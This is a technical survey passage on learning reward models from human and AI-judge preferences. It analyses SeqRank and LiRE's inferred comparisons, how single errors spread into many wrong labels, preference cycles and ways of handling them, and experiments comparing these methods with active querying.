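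In one of their examples, six items have a partial order in which a is above b, c and d, all three are above e, and e is above f. Item b is also known to be above c. These relations give thirteen pairs, but only a and e are separators with any items below them. The consistent method keeps the five pairs that place a above another item and the one that places e above f, and discards the other seven.

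The same test counts against inferences from skips between poor segments. In the earlier example, 80 past winners all rank above 40 skipped segments, which gives 3,200 pairs. The method would keep none of these pairs, because neither the winners nor the skipped segments have a known order among themselves, so no segment is a separator.

These results don't settle whether SeqRank and LiRE give biased estimates. Khetan and Oh assume that, before the person answers, the designer fixes which relationships the person will report, whereas SeqRank's graph depends on the answers. LiRE builds its ranking from many separate answers, so its errors follow a different pattern from those of a person who ranks everything at once. Consistency also depends on the noise model. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) notes that no way of splitting rankings into pairs is consistent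 for every random utility model, the family that includes Plackett–Luce.

### SeqRank's error bound

Hwang and colleagues address the dependence between pairs with a bound on how much worse a reward model can do on new pairs than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(\theta) \le \hat{R}(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta + 1}{S}}\left(2FD + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}\right)$$

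Here R(θ) is the expected loss on new pairs for a model with parameters θ, and R̂(θ) is the average loss on the training pairs. S is the number of training pairs, and Δ is the largest number of other pairs that any one pair depends on. F, D and B depend on the size of the model's parameters and the number of segments in each round.

The possible error shrinks as the number of pairs grows but rises as they depend more on each other. S dependent pairs count as S/(Δ + 1) independent ones. With 100 unrelated answers, Δ is zero and the count is 100. In the sequential version, 100 answers in one round give about 143 pairs, but under Hwang and colleagues' limit on Δ at 95% confidence, they count as between 13 and 14 independent ones. The root version's 192 pairs count as about one independent pair.

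Hwang and colleagues emphasise that the root version's bound shrinks at the same rate as the bound for unrelated pairs, √(ln T / T), where T is the number of rounds. The sequential version's bound shrinks a little more slowly. Dependence between pairs loosens the bounds through constant factors, which these rates leave out.

However, the bound is a worst case and probably far too pessimistic. In a block-placing task on a real robot, with 800 answers, the reward model's accuracy was 75.8% with unrelated pairs, 80.9% with the sequential version and 84.9% with the root version. Hwang and colleagues expect that a tighter bound is possible.

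They also show that the training loss falls faster with more pairs. Their argument assumes a fixed batch size, so a larger set of pairs gives the model more updates in each round. A system with fewer pairs could get the same number of updates by going through its data again, which takes computing time but no human effort.

Besides completeness and transitivity, the theory assumes that segments are drawn at random from the agent's experience and that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which a neural network calculates from each segment. Most importantly, it assumes that the person always chooses the segment with the higher true reward. Under that last assumption, the person would choose A over C every time, so a label of 1 would be correct. The theory therefore doesn't cover a person who would choose C one time in ten.

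### Soft labels and smaller weights

SeqRank and LiRE give every inferred preference a hard label of 1. A soft label would be the probability that the person chooses A, such as 0.9 in the example.

To calculate the soft label for A and C, the system needs the probabilities for the two pairs it asked about. If it takes them from the reward model, the soft label has no effect. The model's reward difference between A and C is the sum of its differences for the other two pairs, so the label always matches the model's own prediction and the gradient on the rewards is zero.

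Soft labels can change the model if the probabilities come from somewhere else, such as several answers to each question. Suppose three out of four answers favour A over B, and three out of four favour B over C. If one person who sometimes makes mistakes gave all the answers, 0.9 is a reasonable label for A over C. But if the answers come from different people who each have a fixed ranking, the share who prefer A to C could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

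A soft label also has to be calibrated to be useful, meaning that people choose A in about nine out of ten pairs labelled 0.9. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that common ranking models are often poorly calibrated. Among reward models for language models, those with higher benchmark accuracy tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. They also proved that a model can be calibrated on smaller groups of items without being calibrated on full rankings.

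The system can also keep hard labels but give each one less weight. If three labels come from two answers, it can multiply each label's loss by two thirds. In the example with normally distributed rewards, this lowers the estimated chance that A beats C from 77% to 71%, close to the 69% that the answers support. For a LiRE list with 4,950 labels from 573 answers, each label would have a weight of about 0.12.

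One mistake anywhere in a chain can make the label wrong, which is a reason to give less weight to pairs joined by longer chains. But if a person ranks all the segments at once, this weighting conflicts with the rule for consistent rank breaking, which requires equal weights when comparing a separator with everything below it. Keeping only neighbours is an extreme case of such weighting, and it gave a biased result in the example above. Reducing the weight of a whole list avoids this problem and preserves the pairs that separate its two ends.

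The system can also remove the dependence by using each segment only once. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits rankings this way for a statistical test. A ranking of ten items gives five pairs instead of 45. These pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, but training a reward model on them alone would leave out most of the ranking.

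The way a system groups pairs during training also affects overfitting and computing time. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt. It split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes. OpenAI's researchers found that shuffling the pairs from all the rankings together made the reward model overfit after a single pass. They therefore kept all pairs from one ranking in the same batch, so that the pairs contributed to one update instead of many. This also saves computation because the network needs to score each answer only once, so nine answers need nine scores instead of 72.

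### Fitting the whole ranking

If a person or an AI model ranks several segments at once, the system can fit the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. This was already an option in robotics before the recent work on language models. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, asked people to rank three trajectories, because recording only the favourite would lose their preference between the other two.

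Zhu and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, both methods converge on the true weights, but direct fitting is more precise when there are many rankings. Their guarantee for a limited number of rankings is worse for direct fitting, which they attribute to a loose proof.

The difference in precision is small for short rankings. The table shows how many independent comparisons one ranking is worth when the segments are equally good and the Plackett–Luce model holds.

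| Segments ranked | Pairs after splitting | Worth when split | Worth when fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.43 |
| 10 | 45 | 12.27 | 14.14 |

Direct fitting needs about 4% fewer rankings for the same precision with three segments, and 13% fewer with ten. Double counting has a much larger effect. A system that treats the 45 pairs from a ranking of ten segments as independent overstates the evidence almost fourfold.

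Choi and colleagues also tried a listwise loss with LiRE. The loss takes ten segments from a list at a time and trains the model to match target scores based on their ranks. With 500 answers, average success was 67.0%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary pairs, but almost all of this difference came from one button-pressing task. With 1,000 answers, pairs did better on six of the eight tasks. The target scores are evenly spaced, which assumes that the gaps between ranks are equal. The person never confirmed this, so the experiment is not a clean test of the Plackett–Luce model.

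Katkuri and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank images of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, closing a door or pressing a button. They trained one reward model on the full rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss and another on rankings split into pairs. In a third method, GPT-5.6 Luna compared only two images per request. All three methods used four requests per training round. The table shows success rates averaged over the three tasks.

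| Images per request | Pairs per request | Plackett–Luce | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | 55.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 45.3% | 54.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 53.7% | 47.7% |

Splitting did better in six of the nine combinations of task and list length, and the Plackett–Luce loss did better in three. The largest relative difference was in the button-pressing task with lists of five images, where Plackett–Luce succeeded 26% of the time and splitting 7%. Even this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.405). Each method had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the experiment could not have detected a difference as small as the theory predicts.

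The same table shows little benefit from the additional pairs. Requests with five images gave ten times as many labelled pairs as requests with two, but the average success rate was slightly lower with both losses.

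## How wrong inferences spread and how to catch them

A wrong answer about two segments that appear in no other comparison adds one wrong label to the training data. A system that infers further comparisons can turn one wrong answer into many wrong labels, and later answers may never reveal the mistake.

### From one wrong answer to eight wrong labels

Suppose LiRE has correctly sorted 15 segments, from the 1st (the worst) to the 15th (the best), and a new segment arrives that is worse than all of them. The system first asks the person to compare it with the 8th, and the person mistakenly says that the new segment is better. The search moves to the upper half of the list, where the person correctly says that the new segment is worse than the 12th, the 10th and the 9th. The system therefore places it between the 8th and the 9th, and eight of its 15 labels are wrong because they rank it above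 segments that are better.

The three correct answers can't reveal the mistake, because a segment that really belonged between the 8th and the 9th would get the same four answers. A mistake on a later question would have produced fewer wrong labels. A mistake on the second question, about the 4th segment, produces four, a mistake on the third produces two, and a mistake on the last produces one.

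If the other answers are right, the new segment always ends up directly beside the one the person misjudged it against. If those two segments are d places apart in the true order, the mistake produces d wrong labels. Mistakes between near-equal segments are therefore fairly harmless, because they produce few wrong labels and those labels concern small differences in reward. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that most mistakes are of this kind. If neighbours in the list differ in reward by 0.5, a person misjudges two neighbours 38% of the time, but misjudges two segments eight places apart only 1.8% of the time.

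Inference increases the number of wrong labels but can reduce their share. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, however obvious the pair, and the new segment is equally likely to belong anywhere in the list. On average, about 6.5% of its 15 labels are wrong, compared with 10% for unrelated pairs. But the wrong labels all rank the same segment too high, or all rank it too low, so they don't cancel out in training. In the example, the worst segment should lose 15 comparisons, but it wins eight and loses seven. Training an untrained reward model on these labels would raise the segment's score slightly instead of lowering it sharply.

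A misplaced segment can also cause later ones to be misplaced. Suppose a 17th segment joins the upper half of the list. The misplaced segment is now in the middle, so the system compares every newcomer with it first. If the next newcomer is the second worst of all, the person correctly says that it is better than the misplaced segment and worse than everything above that segment. The system then places the newcomer just above the misplaced segment, which adds eight wrong labels even though the person made no new mistake.

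SeqRank's root version, which compares each new segment with the best one so far, has a similar weakness but can recover. In the earlier example with ten segments, suppose the person wrongly says that the segment with reward 3 beats the one with reward 8. The system then ranks the segment with reward 3 above all six earlier segments, and four of those labels are wrong. The next segment, with reward 7, correctly beats the segment with reward 3, so the system also wrongly ranks it above the segment with reward 8. The segment with reward 9 then wins, and the labels that follow are correct.

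### What LiRE's noise test covers

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE with a simulated teacher, randomly reversing up to 30% of its strict answers and turning ties into strict preferences at the same rate. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of a reward model trained on unrelated pairs. On a task in which a robot arm pulls a lever, LiRE with 30% noise did better than the other model without noise. But LiRE already had a large lead on this task without noise, succeeding 95.7% of the time with 500 answers, compared with 70.2% for the other model.

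The test is harsher than real life in one respect, because the teacher is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one. It is easier in two others. Each error is independent, whereas a person who overlooks a detail may overlook it in every clip. All the answers also come from a single reward function, so a correct order always exists. The test therefore doesn't cover people with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or groups of people who disagree.

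### Slips, circles and disagreement

A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is the clearest sign that something is wrong. Cycles have several causes, which require different remedies.

The simplest cause is a random slip. Suppose three segments have a true order and each answer comparing two of them is wrong with probability e. The three answers then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). A single slip causes a cycle only if it is between the best and worst segments. A slip between neighbours gives a consistent but wrong order, so checking for cycles misses about two thirds of single slips when all pairs are equally error-prone.

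A person's preferences may also depend on context. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. These preferences don't form a cycle, and a reward model that scores whole segments can represent them. Adding up preferences for separate features, however, would wrongly rank the fast, silent robot first. Context can cause a cycle when a person judges the same segment in different situations. For example, someone might choose a quick walk over a careful one on a dry floor, but the careful one on ice.

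Finally, a cycle can appear when a system combines answers from people who are each consistent. Suppose one person ranks three segments A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. If one person answers that A is better than B and another answers that B is better than C, the system infers that A is better than C, although two of the three people prefer C to A.

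Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preference in every pair only if there is no such cycle. They also show that when at least three people rank the options at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. With three people and three options, the probability is only 1 in 18 if every ranking is equally likely. Real people's rankings agree more than random ones do, so the result is more a warning about large, divided groups than an estimate of how often cycles occur.

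### How often people and AI judges contradict themselves

The best-known evidence of circular preferences in people comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some people chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, since the chances looked almost the same, but chose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series. Tversky selected eight of his 18 volunteers because a first session suggested they might choose this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are.

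Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned even this evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky repeated each question many times and looked at which gamble the person chose more often. But a person whose choices are consistent at any given moment can still produce a cycle in these totals if their ranking changes from day to day, just as three people with different rankings can. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the results are compatible with transitive preferences.

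The evidence that people make mistakes is much stronger. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had 42 people compare videos of a robot arm picking up cans and putting them in bins. Each person judged 105 different pairs, and the system repeated ten of them without marking them as repeats. People using an ordinary interface gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time. Those using an interface that highlighted unusual features and key moments did so 89% of the time, but took 39% longer overall.

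If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a person asked the same question twice gives the same answer with probability (1 − e)² + e². The two results correspond to error rates of about 12% and 6%, which alone would produce cycles in about 10% and 5% of all sets of three segments. The true error rates could be higher, because a person who makes the same mistake twice looks consistent. The estimates may also include changes of mind. In an earlier interview study by Lyu and colleagues, one participant at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, but cared less after seeing that the robot could still pick it up.

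AI judges produce cycles too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, asked language models to compare every pair among four answers to the same question. The judgements contained a cycle for 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the model. Random choices would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time.

How often a judge's preferences form a cycle depends heavily on how many answers it compares. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, used ten answers per question and found that GPT-4o's judgements contained a cycle for 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so if these were independent, a cycle in fewer than 1% of them would be enough to produce the 64% figure. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked for cycles among three long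 answers to a question and found them at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These are all older models, and current ones may be more consistent.

A judge that produces no cycles can still be wrong. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, because ordering by length is transitive.

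### Why inference hides contradictions

SeqRank and LiRE can't produce cycles, however careless the person is. In SeqRank, N answers connect N + 1 segments, so there is only one path between any two segments and no other path can contradict it. LiRE queries only pairs whose order the earlier answers leave open, so either response is consistent with those answers. A lack of contradictions in such data is therefore not evidence that the person was consistent.

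Nobody checks an inferred pair. In the example with 15 segments, the person would probably say that the new segment is worse than the 1st, but the system never asks because it has already inferred the opposite. Pseudo-labels have the same weakness when a model trains on its own confident mistakes. To find such errors, a system has to use some of its queries on comparisons it has already inferred or confidently predicted.

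The system can repeat old questions, as Lyu and colleagues did with about 9% of theirs. This shows how often the person answers wrongly, but asking about an inferred pair tests the inference better. In the example, eight of the new segment's 15 labels are wrong, so checking one at random has a 53% chance of exposing the mistake.

The system can also use a new segment's position to find likely mistakes. If the person gets the first question wrong and the later ones right, the segment always ends up next to the middle of the list. If one answer in ten is wrong regardless of reward, a segment that lands directly above or below the middle one has only about an even chance of belonging there. The system could repeat the first question for these segments. About one new segment in six lands in one of these two places, so the check adds only about 4% to the number of questions. Repeating the question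 doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake again, so asking someone else or showing a longer clip may be better.

### Handling a contradiction

Once a system asks some checking questions, it needs a procedure for answers that conflict. The following one builds on the preference graph.

1. When a person says that A is better than B, the system looks for a chain of arrows from B to A.
2. If there is no such chain, it adds the arrow and updates the inferred pairs.
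3. If there is one, it holds the new answer back and repeats the questions that form the cycle, with other questions in between.
4. If an answer changes, the system asks that question once more, keeps the majority answer and updates the inferred pairs.
5. If the cycle comes back, the system keeps the person's answers but stops using them for inference.

Repeating the questions helps separate slips from real cycles. At an error rate of 12%, a person with a genuinely circular preference gives the same three answers again 68% of the time, compared with 9% if a slip caused the cycle. Repeating the questions a second time makes the distinction much clearer.

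| Cause of the cycle | What repeating the questions shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A random slip | The cycle usually disappears | Correct the answer and update the inferred pairs |
| A preference that runs in a circle | The cycle returns | Keep the answers, but infer nothing from them |
| A preference that depends on context | The cycle disappears when the context is fixed | Keep a separate graph for each context |
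| Disagreement between people | Each person is consistent | Keep a separate graph for each person |

When the system corrects an answer, it must also remove the inferred pairs that depend on it. It should either store the supporting answers with each inferred pair, or delete all the inferred pairs and deduce them again from the remaining answers, which is quick for a few hundred segments. If the system withdraws the mistaken answer about the 8th segment, the eight wrong labels disappear. The seven labels that place the new segment below the 9th to 15th remain, because a correct answer supports them. The search can then resume in the lower half of the list.

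Other safeguards limit which pairs the system infers. One is to reject inferences from long chains, since each added link is another chance of error. The benefit is limited because the first segment in a chain is often better than the last even when one link is wrong. If all orders are equally likely beforehand and each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a label inferred from a chain of two answers is right 84% of the time, and one inferred from three is right 82% of the time. Long chains are even more reliable if people make mistakes mostly on close pairs, since the ends of a long chain tend to be far apart.

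Requiring two independent chains is more effective. If A beats B and B beats C, and A also beats D and D beats C, the label for A over C is right 97% of the time under the same assumptions, compared with 90% for asking about A and C directly. The two chains must not share an answer, because an error in it would affect both. The rule would remove every inferred pair from SeqRank, which never has more than one chain between two segments. Nobody seems to have tested either restriction in reward learning.

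### Removing arrows

If there are many cycles and no chance to ask again, a system can remove the cycles by deleting as few arrows as possible. Finding the smallest set to delete is very slow for large graphs, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues use an approximate method from 1993, as do Hu and colleagues. It builds a ranking from both ends. Any item that nothing beats goes to the front, and any item that beats nothing goes to the back. If no such item remains, the one with the most wins minus losses goes to the front. After placing every item, the method deletes the arrows that contradict the ranking. For eight answers, this takes less than a thousandth of a second.

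The system must do this using only the person's answers, before it adds any inferred pairs. Suppose that, in the example with 15 segments, the person later says correctly that the 1st segment is better than the new one. The inferred pairs include eight wrong arrows, from the new segment to the 1st through the 8th, all based on one slip. The system could break the cycles by deleting either these eight arrows or the one correct arrow, so a rule that deletes the fewest arrows would remove the correct answer. Among the person's own answers, only one conflicts with the new answer, which is a reason to ask again.

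Hu and colleagues had AI judges choose the best of ten answers to each question, with and without removing cycles from the judges' preferences. To remove cycles, they weight each preference by its strength and try to delete the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every cycle. This raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.0 points for single judges, and from 54.9 to 56.1 for three small judges combined. The largest judge's score on programming questions rose from 61.0 to 68.9.

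Hu and colleagues also prove that combining enough judges and then removing cycles recovers the true preferences with high probability, provided each judge is wrong less than half the time and the judges' errors are independent. Language models often share biases, such as favoring long answers, and adding more judges with the same bias doesn't remove it.

During training, a system by Liu, Zhang and colleagues compares several answers from the model being trained, deletes the arrows that cause cycles, and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.9, compared with 48.4 for a standard pairwise method. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5, compared with 50.2. The next best methods reached 52.0 and 51.9, and scores vary by about a point, so the advantage over the strongest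 alternatives is uncertain. The method also assumes that most cycles come from random errors. If a cycle reflects a real preference, deleting an arrow discards a judgment the judge meant and imposes an arbitrary order.

### Treating a cycle as a tie

A more cautious option is to treat all the segments in a cycle as equally good. The system finds each group in which every segment can be reached from every other by following arrows, labels every pair within the group as a tie, and keeps the arrows between groups. This avoids choosing which answer to discard, but one bad arrow can erase a lot of information. If one wrong answer places the worst segment in a ranked list above the best, the whole list becomes one tied group.

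*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) tested this method in a car assistant that judges which of 40 objects are most useful to a driver. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method sorted the objects into about two groups on average, compared with 3.56 in the user's real preferences. It preserved only 14% of the user's strict preferences, while a method that counts each object's wins preserved 85%.

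The tie method had the best results with all three judges on a measure that also penalises ranking objects the user considers equal. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a system can score well on the measure while ranking hardly anything. With Llama 2 as the judge, the method put almost all the objects into a single group and still scored better than counting wins did with any judge.

### Modelling cycles instead

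If some cycles are real, the reward model itself can represent them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each response an ordinary reward and also a vector. In the simplest case, the vector is a direction on a circle with angle θ, and the score for A over B is

$$s(A,B) = r(A) - r(B) + c\,\sin(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

The probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−s), as in the Bradley–Terry model. c depends on the prompt and sets the strength of the circular part. If A, B and C have equal rewards and angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and c is 1, the model predicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A reward alone could not put all three probabilities above 50%. A response whose reward is more than c above the others beats each of them more than half the time, so the model can represent a clear winner alongside a cycle.

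Compared with the Bradley–Terry model, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 55.9% to 57.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 70.1% to 71.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains are small, and they don't show that people's preferences are circular, since the extra numbers may help the model in other ways. Huang and colleagues note that the circular part may have picked up some ordinary ranking information.

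This kind of model conflicts with inference by transitivity. A person who prefers A to B and B to C might still prefer C to A, so the first two answers don't settle the third. Adding inferred pairs to the training data would also train the model to rule out cycles. Without inference, the system has to ask about many more pairs, which can be too much for the person. Shankar and colleagues tested a method that doesn't assume transitivity with ten people who have paralysis. It needed up to 153 comparisons to cover three settings of an assistive robot, and the participants completed about 41 in the half hour allowed.

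## Testing inferred comparisons against plain active querying

A fair test of whether inferring comparisons works better than asking better questions would give both approaches the same number of answers and keep everything else equal, but no published experiment appears to do this. The tests of SeqRank and LiRE come closest. Both methods beat their rivals by a wide margin, but inference explains only part of the difference.

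### SeqRank against random pairs

Hwang and colleagues trained agents on eleven simulated tasks. In five, a body walks, runs or hops, and in the other six, a robot arm handles an object. They compared three ways of using the same number of answers: random unrelated pairs, SeqRank's sequential version (each segment against the previous one) and its root version (each segment against the best so far). The simulated teacher always chose the segment with the higher true reward. The number of answers ranged from 200 for a running cheetah to 40,000 for a walking humanoid.

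The table shows percentage success rates on the robot-arm tasks, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives results for agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | Answers | Random pairs | Sequential | Root | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 10,000 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Open a door | 10,000 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Open a drawer | 20,000 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
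| Sweep an object into a goal | 10,000 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Open a window | 1,000 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 99.9 |
| Use a hammer | 10,000 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 48.8 | 91.5 |
| Average | | 65.7 | 66.5 | 82.1 | 96.6 |

The root version averaged 25.0% higher than random pairs, or about 16 percentage points. The sequential version gained only 1.2% and did worse on three tasks, most clearly at sweeping an object into a goal. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the dependence between its inferred pairs may be the cause. Chance is another explanation, because results on the sweeping task varied so much between runs that two identical methods could easily differ by 13 points.

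The root version earned 29.0% more total reward than random pairs across the five walking, running and hopping tasks. Almost two thirds of that gain came from a four-legged robot, whose reward rose from 353.5 to 728.8. The cheetah gained 7% and the two-legged walker 5%. Only the gains for the four-legged robot and the hopper are clearly larger than the variation between runs. But the root version did better on all eleven tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 2,048 times if it made no difference.

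Hwang and colleagues also tested SeqRank with 35 people on the cheetah task. Five trained agents from scratch with 200 answers. Their agents earned 47.7% more reward with the root version than with random pairs, and 38.6% more with the sequential version. The other thirty gave 20 answers each to fine-tune models that had already learned from a simulated teacher. Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from one to five, giving random pairs 2.20, the sequential version 3.00 and the root version 3.93.

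In the block-placing test on a real robot, the agent trained first in a simulator and then for 3,000 steps on the robot, with a fresh reward model and 800 answers. It succeeded 34.4% of the time with random pairs, 41.0% with the sequential version and 50.5% with the root version.

None of these experiments compares against active querying, since the baseline draws its pairs at random. They also don't separate the effect of the inferred labels from the effect of how queries are chosen, because every query in the root version includes the best segment so far. Training an agent on the root version's answers without the inferred pairs would show how much each part contributes.

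### LiRE against a method that chooses its questions

Choi and colleagues included an active method, OPRL, which queries the pairs on which its reward models disagree most. In their eight robot-arm tasks, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The table shows success rates in percent with 500 answers, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Random pairs | OPRL | SeqRank | LiRE | True reward |
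|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 9.6 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 67.2 | 88.3 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| Close a box | 10.3 | 4.7 | 13.2 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| Turn a dial | 50.2 | 54.3 | 65.6 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
| Sweep an object | 79.8 | 94.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 98.3 |
| Sweep an object into a goal | 24.8 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 49.1 | 78.8 |
| Open a drawer | 98.1 | 94.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
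| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 54.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| Average | 40.4 | 42.5 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 86.1 |

LiRE beat OPRL on seven of the eight tasks. OPRL won at sweeping, where even random pairs did slightly better than LiRE. With 1,000 answers, LiRE's average rose to 82.9%, while OPRL's stayed at 43.0%.

LiRE's large lead over OPRL doesn't show how LiRE would compare with an active querying method that chooses questions well, because OPRL's choice of questions hardly helped. OPRL beat random pairs by two points with 500 answers and was slightly behind them with 1,000. On a second set of recordings, made by an expert with noise added to its actions, OPRL did worse than random pairs on two of three tasks.

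### Separating the list from the scoring formula

LiRE also changes how the reward model turns rewards into predictions. The other reward models in the table use the Bradley–Terry formula, but LiRE uses

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{r(A)}{r(A) + r(B)}$$

where both rewards must be positive. This gives the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry if each new reward is *e* raised to the power of the old one. Old rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two gaps used to be equal, but the upper gap is now almost three times as large as the lower one. An agent trained on the new rewards therefore has much more to gain by turning good behaviour into excellent behaviour.

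Choi and colleagues tested the list and the formula separately, again with 500 answers.

| Task | Neither | List only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| Turn a dial | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Pull a lever | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 |

On the dial task, the new formula alone provides almost all of the improvement. On the box task, the formula alone does almost nothing and the list alone helps somewhat, but together they help far more than the sum of their separate effects. Random pairs with the new formula and no inferred comparisons beat OPRL on all three tasks, including by 23 points on the dial task. Since OPRL used the ordinary formula, much of LiRE's lead over it may come from the new formula.

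The list still matters, since LiRE kept an 18-point lead over unrelated pairs when both used the ordinary formula and trained for longer. Switching SeqRank to the new formula raised its average from 50.3% to 61.8% and cut LiRE's lead over it from about 24 points to 13.

Choi and colleagues also varied the length of the lists while keeping the new formula and the total of 500 answers. When the task was pressing a button from above, success rose from 36.9% with unrelated pairs to 53.6% with ten answers per list and 77.7% with a single list. When the task was pulling a lever, lists of ten answers did about as well as unrelated pairs (70.5% and 70.2%), but lists of 20 reached 92.7% and a single list reached 99.3%. This is good evidence that longer lists make better training data, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the inferred labels or from comparing the same segment several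 times.

A system can also combine lists with active querying. After finishing each list, it trains several reward models and uses their disagreement to choose segments for the next list. In the three tasks that Choi and colleagues report, this combination did better than plain LiRE at pulling a lever and sweeping an object into a goal, but worse at pressing a button. They suspect that choosing segments by disagreement can lead the system to pick too many similar ones, which are hard to tell apart.

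The test with human answers used a new set of recordings of the button task and 200 answers for each method. With the ordinary formula, the success rate was 38.0% for random pairs, 40.9% for SeqRank and 78.3% for LiRE. With the new formula, the rates were 43.3%, 74.1% and 90.7%, in the same order. One of the paper's authors gave all the answers, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods work with people who are new to the task.

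### How strong active querying is today

Disagreement between reward models is a weak guide to what to ask, and newer methods use better ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions that should help to identify the best behaviour, rather than questions that improve the reward model everywhere. Their system trains several reward models and then uses each one to train a value model, which estimates how much reward an agent can still expect to collect. It asks about the trajectories A and B for which two value models V₁ and V₂ give the largest value of

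$$\left|\left(V_1(A) - V_2(A)\right) - \left(V_1(B) - V_2(B)\right)\right|$$

Suppose V₁ gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 4, while V₂ gives them 5 and 9. V₁ puts A ahead by 6 and V₂ puts B ahead by 4, so their margins differ by 10, and the answer to a query about the pair will show which model is wrong. If V₂ instead gives A and B values of 13 and 7, both models put A ahead by 6. The difference is then 0, and the answer can't help choose between the models even though they give different values to both items.

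With ten answers per task, OPRIDE averaged a score of 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for OPRL. On seven tasks, Yang and colleagues changed only the rule for selecting questions. The average score was 58.1 with random questions, 56.8 with questions chosen by disagreement, and 83.5 with OPRIDE's rule. Choosing by disagreement beat random choice on three of the seven tasks.

Inference adds little with only ten answers, which are enough to sort about six segments and so give 15 labelled pairs. It is an open question whether a ranked list could match OPRIDE with several hundred answers.

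Choosing questions by expected information requires many plausible reward models, and training a separate neural network for each is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make this practical by varying one network's weights along 200 directions and keeping a probability distribution over those variations. Their method, PreferenceEKF, updates the distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. It can then draw a hundred reward models from the distribution and look for the question with the highest mutual information.

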